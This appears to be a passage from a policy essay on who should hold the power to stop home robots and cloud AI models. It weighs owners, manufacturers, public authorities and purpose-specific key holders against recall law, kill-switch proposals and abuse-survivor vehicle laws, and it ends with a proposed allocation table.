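Anthropic objected that the June order amounted to "recalling a commercial model". But when governments recall ordinary products, they rarely act directly on the ones in people's homes. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission can ask a court to act against an imminent hazard. In other cases, it must offer the company a formal hearing before it can force a recall, and that process can take years. In 2012 it began a case against Zen Magnets over small magnets that could injure children who swallowed them, and it didn't order a recall until 2017. Nearly all American recalls are therefore voluntary, as Samsung's was.

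National authorities in the EU can order recalls too. They normally have to give the company at least ten working days to respond, but they can act sooner in an emergency. Since December 2024 the General Product Safety Regulation has also required companies to contact the affected customers they can identify and, in most cases, offer them a choice of remedies.

| Power | What officials must find | Company's chance to object first | Effect in the home | What customers get |
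|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department letter | An unacceptable risk of use by hostile military intelligence, or an emerging technology that needs control | None | The service can stop within hours | Nothing |
| AI Kill Switch Act, if passed | A covered incident | None | The service slows, loses functions or stops | A notice, where practicable |
| American recall order | A substantial product hazard | A formal hearing | The owner decides whether to respond | A repair, replacement or refund |
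| EU recall order | A dangerous product | At least ten working days, except in emergencies | The owner decides whether to respond | Usually a choice between at least two of those remedies |

A recall works slowly because owners can ignore it, as many Galaxy Note 7 owners did. A government order to an AI company avoids that problem, since users can't keep a cloud model running after the company turns it off. But the order may leave customers paying for a robot that can no longer do everything it did before, without the repair, replacement or refund they would get for a recalled heater.

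Recall law may also be hard to apply to a language model. The American statute covers an "article" sold to consumers, which clearly includes a robot but may not include software in a data centre. If the model started giving the father's robot dangerous instructions, the commission might have to seek a recall of the robot, even though switching to a different model could fix the problem.

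## The case for each holder, tested on hard cases

Someone must have the final say over stopping a robot in another person's home. Property scholars, manufacturers, legislators and civil liberties groups disagree about who that should be. Numbering the premises of each argument makes its weaknesses easier to see.

### The owner

Fairfield (2017), in *The 'Internet of Things' is Sending Us Back to the Middle Ages*, compares people who buy connected devices to peasants on a feudal lord's land. Fairfield, a law professor at Washington and Lee University, objects that companies sell a product but still claim to own the software inside it. mguhlin's *MyNotes*, a reader's blog, lists four rights from his book *Owned*: to modify property, to sell it, to use it without interference and to exclude others from using it. For a home robot, the argument would be:

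1. A person who buys a robot owns all of it, including the copy of the software inside.
2. Owners have the right to use their property without interference.
3. A remote switch that someone else controls interferes with that right.
4. The owner bears most of the consequences of stopping the robot or leaving it on.
5. Therefore, the owner should decide who, if anyone, can switch it off.

The law professor Aaron Perzanowski and his co-authors Chris Hoofnagle and Aniket Kesari want buyers to have a kill switch that would cut a product's link to its maker, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Living in a 'tethered' economy* (2020). Their 2019 paper, *The Tethered Economy*, warns that automated enforcement may replace legal process, leaving customers with rights only in theory. Consumer Reports, PIRG and the Electronic Frontier Foundation have asked the FTC for guidance on the same problem,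 Truth in Advertising reports.

Makers reject premise 1. Perzanowski and Schultz report in *The End of Ownership* that Deere told the US Copyright Office that farmers had only "an implied license" to operate their tractors, and that Apple called iPhone users "licensees, not owners" of their copies of its software. But they also describe a lawsuit by Chamberlain, which made garage door openers, against a rival that sold a compatible remote control. A federal appeals court held in that case that people who buy a product with embedded software have an inherent right to use their copy.

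Premise 4 is weaker, because a robot can break a visiting nurse's wrist. Fairfield himself accepts some basic rules on public health and the environment. An older American ruling set a similar limit. AT&T had forbidden customers to fit a small privacy attachment to their phones, and the court said customers could use their phones in ways that were "privately beneficial without becoming publicly detrimental". A robot without its grip limit could easily fail that test.

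The best reply is that a government can make rules for owners without holding a switch. For example, it can fine someone for driving a dangerous car and doesn't need a way to stop the engine. That works if the danger develops slowly and the owner responds to warnings. It wouldn't work for everyone, since many Galaxy Note 7 owners ignored repeated warnings about a fire risk.

### The manufacturer

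Makers have argued mainly for control over their software. The case for also giving them the off switch is that they can make devices safer. Crootof gives an example from 2018, when Consumer Reports criticised the braking of Tesla's Model 3 and the company shortened the car's stopping distance by 19 feet with a software update.

1. The maker gets reports from the whole fleet, so it can recognise a defect before any one household can.
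2. It can correct or stop every robot within hours.
3. It may have to compensate people its robots injure.
4. This liability gives it good reason to stop dangerous robots and leave the others alone.
5. Therefore, the maker should decide.

Premise 4 is only half true, because a maker seldom faces consequences for stopping a safe robot. Amazon once deleted customers' copies of *1984* from their Kindle e-readers during a dispute with a publisher, and gave refunds. It also erased the Kindle of Linn Nygaard, a Norwegian customer, citing unspecified abuse of its policies. Perzanowski and Schultz suspect it did so because she lived in a country where the Kindle Store hadn't opened. Amazon restored her books after worldwide press coverage, which most customers can't count on.

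Makers can also refuse to use a switch when they should use it. In 2024, supporters of a California bill on domestic abuse wrote that carmakers "routinely" denied survivors' requests to cut off an abuser's remote access, according to The Markup's *Car Tracking Can Enable Domestic Abuse* (2024). The supporters had reason to emphasise the refusals. But carmakers also have a reason to refuse, because they may face a complaint if they wrongly cut off a paying account holder and probably won't if they do nothing.

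Makers could reply that lawmakers should correct the incentives and leave the decision with the party that has the data. Crootof's proposed liability for careless remote interference would partly correct the incentives. But the maker would still judge disputes between members of a household, and data on battery temperatures doesn't help with those.

### A public authority

Lieu, the congressman behind the AI Kill Switch Act, argues that societies routinely build kill switches into powerful machines and that governments already remove contaminated food and hazardous products from sale. He wants officials to restrict an AI model first and shut it down only if nothing less will work. His argument extends to robots as follows:

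1. A dangerous robot or AI model can harm people who never agreed to use it.
2. Owners and companies have private reasons to keep it running.
3. Officials answer to the public and can weigh everyone's losses.
4. They can identify real dangers quickly and accurately enough.
5. Therefore, a public authority should decide.

Lieu's examples support him less than he suggests. He mentions jet skis and iPhones, but the rider of a jet ski wears the cord that stops it, and the owner of a stolen iPhone decides whether to erase it. He also cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their models. The poll doesn't settle who should be able to order a shutdown, or whether voters want officials to be able to stop a robot in their kitchen.

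Premise 4 is the hardest to defend. CyberScoop objects that the bill gives officials too much discretion and that a company's revenue and computing power are poor measures of danger. A home robot that is cheap to train could still break someone's bones. Premise 3 fails for people abroad, because a family in Oslo can't vote out the American officials who shut off its devices. CyberScoop expects the bill to add to European fears that Washington could shut off American technology at will.

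Supporters can answer that officials don't have to be the first to spot every danger, as long as they have the power to demand evidence and overrule a company that won't act. This is a good argument for a public authority as a backstop, but not for having officials decide every ordinary case.

### A different holder for each purpose

Crootof comes closest to dividing authority by purpose, although she writes about liability. She would hold a company to a higher standard if it interferes with a device for its own benefit, perhaps presuming it liable for any harm. A lower standard might apply if the company is genuinely trying to protect users or follow a new regulation. The Electronic Frontier Foundation also distinguishes between switches, having opposed California's phone mandate but supported the bill that lets abuse survivors cut off remote access to a car.

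1. People want to stop robots for different reasons, including injury, theft, debt and abuse.
2. No single party has the best evidence and the least reason to misuse the power in all these cases.
3. Rules and design can keep a power granted for one purpose from serving another.
4. Therefore, each purpose should have its own holder, standard of evidence and method of restoration.

Premise 3 is vulnerable because people lie about their reasons. A lender that has to wait 30 days to lock a robot could report it stolen on the first day. A maker in a dispute with a customer could claim to have found a safety problem.

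Limiting what each key can do would help. The lender's key might have no effect on the robot's legs, for example, whatever reason the lender gives. People with stronger keys could still make false reports, so the system would also need a public log and a penalty for lying. It would also be complicated. Several organisations could stop the father's robot, so it should be able to tell him which one did, why, and whom to call.

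### Six cases

| Case | Owner decides | Maker decides | Public authority decides | Authority divided by purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A battery defect in 50,000 robots | Each owner gets a warning and chooses | All the robots stop, perhaps at once | Officials order a recall, probably more slowly | The maker stops them in stages, and people who need care get a replacement first |
| A registered owner who controls his partner | He keeps control | The maker judges between them | A court decides | She cuts his remote access at once, and the account waits for evidence |
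| A missed payment | The lender must sue or repossess the robot | The maker enforces the contract | The lender needs official permission | The lender can limit conveniences after notice, but not care |
| An owner who removes the safety limits | He can, at least until he endangers others | The maker locks the robot | It depends on whether a rule forbids it | The maker stops the dangerous function |
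| A bankrupt maker | The owner is free to act but may lack the means | Nobody decides, or whoever buys the key does | Officials decide, if they can get the key | The owner takes over with a replacement key |
| An order cutting off the cloud model | The owner has no say over the supplier's servers | The robot's maker has no say either | The order stands | The order stands, but it can't disable the rest of the robot |

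Suppose the battery defect sets one robot in 10,000 on fire each month, or five out of 50,000. If a tenth of the robots each spend ten minutes a day lifting people, then on average robots are holding up about 35 people at any moment. Cutting the power immediately could drop all of them. Waiting ten minutes for the lifts to finish adds roughly a 1 in 900 chance of a fire somewhere. The robots should therefore put people down before shutting off, whoever holds the switch.

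It is harder to decide whether the care robots should stop that day. Replacing one with a carer costs the father's family $90 a day and avoids a 1 in 300,000 daily chance of a fire. That is worthwhile only if an average fire would do more than $27 million of harm, nearly twice the figure NHTSA uses for a road death. Going without a laundry-folding robot for a day does almost no harm, so those robots should stop at once. The care robots could run for a few more days, away from anything flammable, while the maker arranges carers. If the daily fire risk were 1 in 10,000, the break-even point would fall to $900,000, and the care robots should stop too.

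A single command from the maker to the whole fleet treats homes where someone needs care the same as homes where no one does, and so does a standard recall. The owner knows whether anyone in her home needs care, but she can't measure the fire risk, and her downstairs neighbours have no say in her decision. Dividing authority between the maker and the household works better here because the decision needs facts from both.

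The abusive owner is the worst case for the property argument. A man who paid for the robot can watch his partner through its cameras and order it to follow her, and a rule that the owner decides also gives him the off switch. New York and California have dealt with a similar problem in cars. A survivor who proves legal possession of the car can require the manufacturer to end an abuser's remote access within two business days, for free, according to IAPP's *New state laws protect abuse survivors from misuse of vehicle connectivity*. New York accepts proof that the couple were married when they bought or leased the car.

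If a request takes two business days, one made on Friday evening might not take effect until Tuesday. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1394* (2024) raised this concern about survivors who need the car to escape. To address it, California requires a control inside the car that immediately turns off remote access to the car's location. The control needs no password and doesn't alert the account holder, and only someone in the car can reverse it. IAPP gives July 2026 as the start date for many existing cars, but California's *Vehicle Code section 28246* now sets a deadline of July 1, 2027, for 2027 and older models, where technically feasible. Every new car with remote location access must have the control from the 2031 model year.

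A robot needs the same kind of control, but using it shouldn't require proof of possession, because a robot's camera can watch a woman who has no claim to the robot. Living in the home should be enough to let her cut off remote viewing and commands. The abuser may still notice that the camera is off and retaliate, even if the switch sends no alert.

Under the property argument, who controls the off switch after a missed payment depends on whether the family bought the robot or subscribes to it. The daughter who borrows to buy a Neo owns it, subject to the lender's claim. If she subscribes, 1X owns the robot and has the right to exclude others, even after 41 months at $499 a month, when she will have paid more than the purchase price. If we protect the father because he depends on the robot, the type of contract shouldn't matter much.

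The Arizona House of Representatives' *electronic equipment; modifications* (2026), a bill also called the True Ownership Act, would bar makers from disabling a device "solely because" its owner had modified it. The owner could recover up to $1,000 per violation, or three times his losses if the maker acted knowingly. A family paying for a carer would spend $1,000 in 12 days. FastDemocracy's *electronic equipment; modifications* (2026) lists the last action as February 9, 2026, when a House committee kept the bill on its calendar.

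The bill doesn't protect modifications that break federal law, and it exempts vehicles and medical devices. Those exceptions probably wouldn't cover an ordinary home robot without its grip limit, because the United States has no coherent federal rules for such robots. The maker could argue that it locked the robot because it was dangerous, not solely because the owner had modified it. A judge would then have to decide which modifications are dangerous enough to justify a lock, which the bill should have specified. An owner who raises the speed limit in an empty workshop mostly endangers himself, but one who removes the grip limit before the nurse visits could injure her wrist. Disabling only the hand would protect the nurse and let the owner keep using the rest of the robot.

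The case for the manufacturer fails if it goes bankrupt, because that case depends on a company that monitors its robots and fears lawsuits. Recognizing the owner's property rights doesn't help much either. Perzanowski and Schultz mention HDGiants, which sold high-quality audio and video files and then went bankrupt. Customers who had paid for the files lost access when the servers closed. To avoid the same problem, robot owners would need software and keys that work without the company.

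The owner's case is weaker for a different reason when an order targets the cloud model. The Chamberlain ruling protects a buyer's use of the copy of the software inside the product, but the cloud model runs in a data centre. Her claim to keep using the model would be much stronger if it ran on the robot's own chips.

### Where the precedents stop fitting

Phones, cars and tractors are fairly safe when they are off. A tractor that won't start costs the farmer money but doesn't usually injure him. Rules for these products can therefore concentrate on whether a stop is justified. A home robot can hurt someone by moving, by collapsing when it loses power, or by failing to bring a meal that person depends on, so its rules also have to cover how it stops and what happens to the user afterwards.

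Electricity may be a closer precedent for a robot that provides care. Many American states make utilities delay disconnection for unpaid bills if a doctor certifies that someone in the home is seriously ill. A similar certificate could protect the father's robot without its maker having to study video of him to find out that he needs help. But a utility can spread unpaid bills over all its customers, while a small lender may stop financing robots for people who are ill.

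Updates cause a problem that the older products mostly didn't have. A litigator writing on Mondaq asks what counts as a robot's "design" if its decision-making keeps changing after the sale. Updates also make it unclear what someone has consented to. Suppose the daughter accepts a lender's lock when the robot can only fold laundry, and a year later an update teaches it to lift her father out of bed. Under the same clause, the lender can now lock the robot and leave him in bed. An update that adds care should reopen any earlier agreement about switching the robot off, and the maker should retest how the robot stops before releasing the update.

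A robot may also rely on a person to do some of its work. The Mondaq article puts Neo at 60 to 70% autonomy, with a remote operator doing the rest, though 1X now says Neo works autonomously by default. The owner can demand that nobody disable her robot, but she can't claim a right to the operator's labour.

### One way to divide the switch

The allocation below is one defensible reading of the cases. A dagger marks an entry that a reasonable person could fill in differently.

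| Purpose | Who may trigger the stop | Evidence | Notice | Who can reverse it | Who pays for a wrongful stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate danger nearby | Anyone present | None | None | The user or owner | Nobody for a brief pause, but the maker if the stop injures someone |
| A defect in the whole model | The maker or a safety regulator | Test results or injury reports, with a laboratory check within 24 hours† | A warning, and time to put people down | The maker after a repair, if the laboratory agrees | Whoever ordered the stop† |
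| Theft | The owner or another authorised user | A login and a police report | None | Any authorised user | Whoever made a false report |
| Spying or control by an account holder | Anyone living in the home, for remote access only† | None at first, but documents to change the account | None to the account holder† | Someone at the robot, or a court | Nobody, because the robot still works† |
| Unpaid debt | The lender, for functions other than care† | An undisputed payment 30 days overdue† | 15 days, to the borrower and the user | The lender within an hour of payment, or a court | The lender, with no limit on the total |
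| Removed safety limits | The maker, for the dangerous function only | A log or inspection showing that the limit is gone† | The same day, with reasons | The owner by restoring the limit, or an independent technician | The maker |
| Bankruptcy or the end of support | Nobody, except for a known danger | Proof of any danger | Six months, or as soon as the maker expects to close | The owner, with a replacement key | A fund the maker paid into earlier† |
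| A dangerous AI model | A public authority | Written findings, with court review within a week† | Enough time to end tasks safely and switch to a backup | The authority or a court, including at a user's request | The government, if a court overturns the order† |

The last column treats a stop as wrongful if it proves unjustified, even if whoever ordered it was careful. Crootof's lower standard for genuine safety measures would excuse more honest mistakes. Makers would prefer her standard, because a company that has to pay for every false alarm may wait too long to act on a real one. The argument for the stricter rule is that somebody has to pay the carer during a mistaken shutdown, and a company with 50,000 customers can spread the cost better than one family can. As a compromise, the maker could be required to cover replacement care in every case, but to pay for other losses only if it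 was careless.

Insurance doesn't clearly cover these costs yet. According to the Mondaq article, a homeowner's policy might pay for a visitor's injury, but insurers probably didn't write manufacturers' policies for products that keep learning. The risk of a wrongful stop is even newer than the risk from such products.

Letting anyone in the home cut remote access protects a partner from an abusive owner, but it can hurt someone who needs supervision. A father with dementia might turn off access because the camera annoys him, and his daughter would then not know if he fell. She could ask a court or a doctor to approve an exception. An abuser could seek the same exception by claiming that his partner is confused, so the decision shouldn't rest on the account holder's word.

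A robot could tell its maker whenever an owner removes a safety limit, but if it reports every modification, the owner loses much of the privacy that Fairfield wants to protect. Without any reports, the maker may not learn that the limit is missing until the nurse takes legal action. As with homemade weapons, software on the robot could block the dangerous action without reporting anything. If the owner removed that software too, only an inspection or a witness would reveal it.

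Making the government pay for a mistaken order probably has the least political support of any entry. If 100,000 households each needed a carer at $90 a day for 19 days, the length of time Fable was unavailable, the bill would be $171 million. The prospect of that bill might make officials hesitate to stop a model that was dangerous, but it might also make them examine the evidence more carefully before sending a letter on a Friday evening. They could avoid most of the bill by letting the robots switch to a backup model first.
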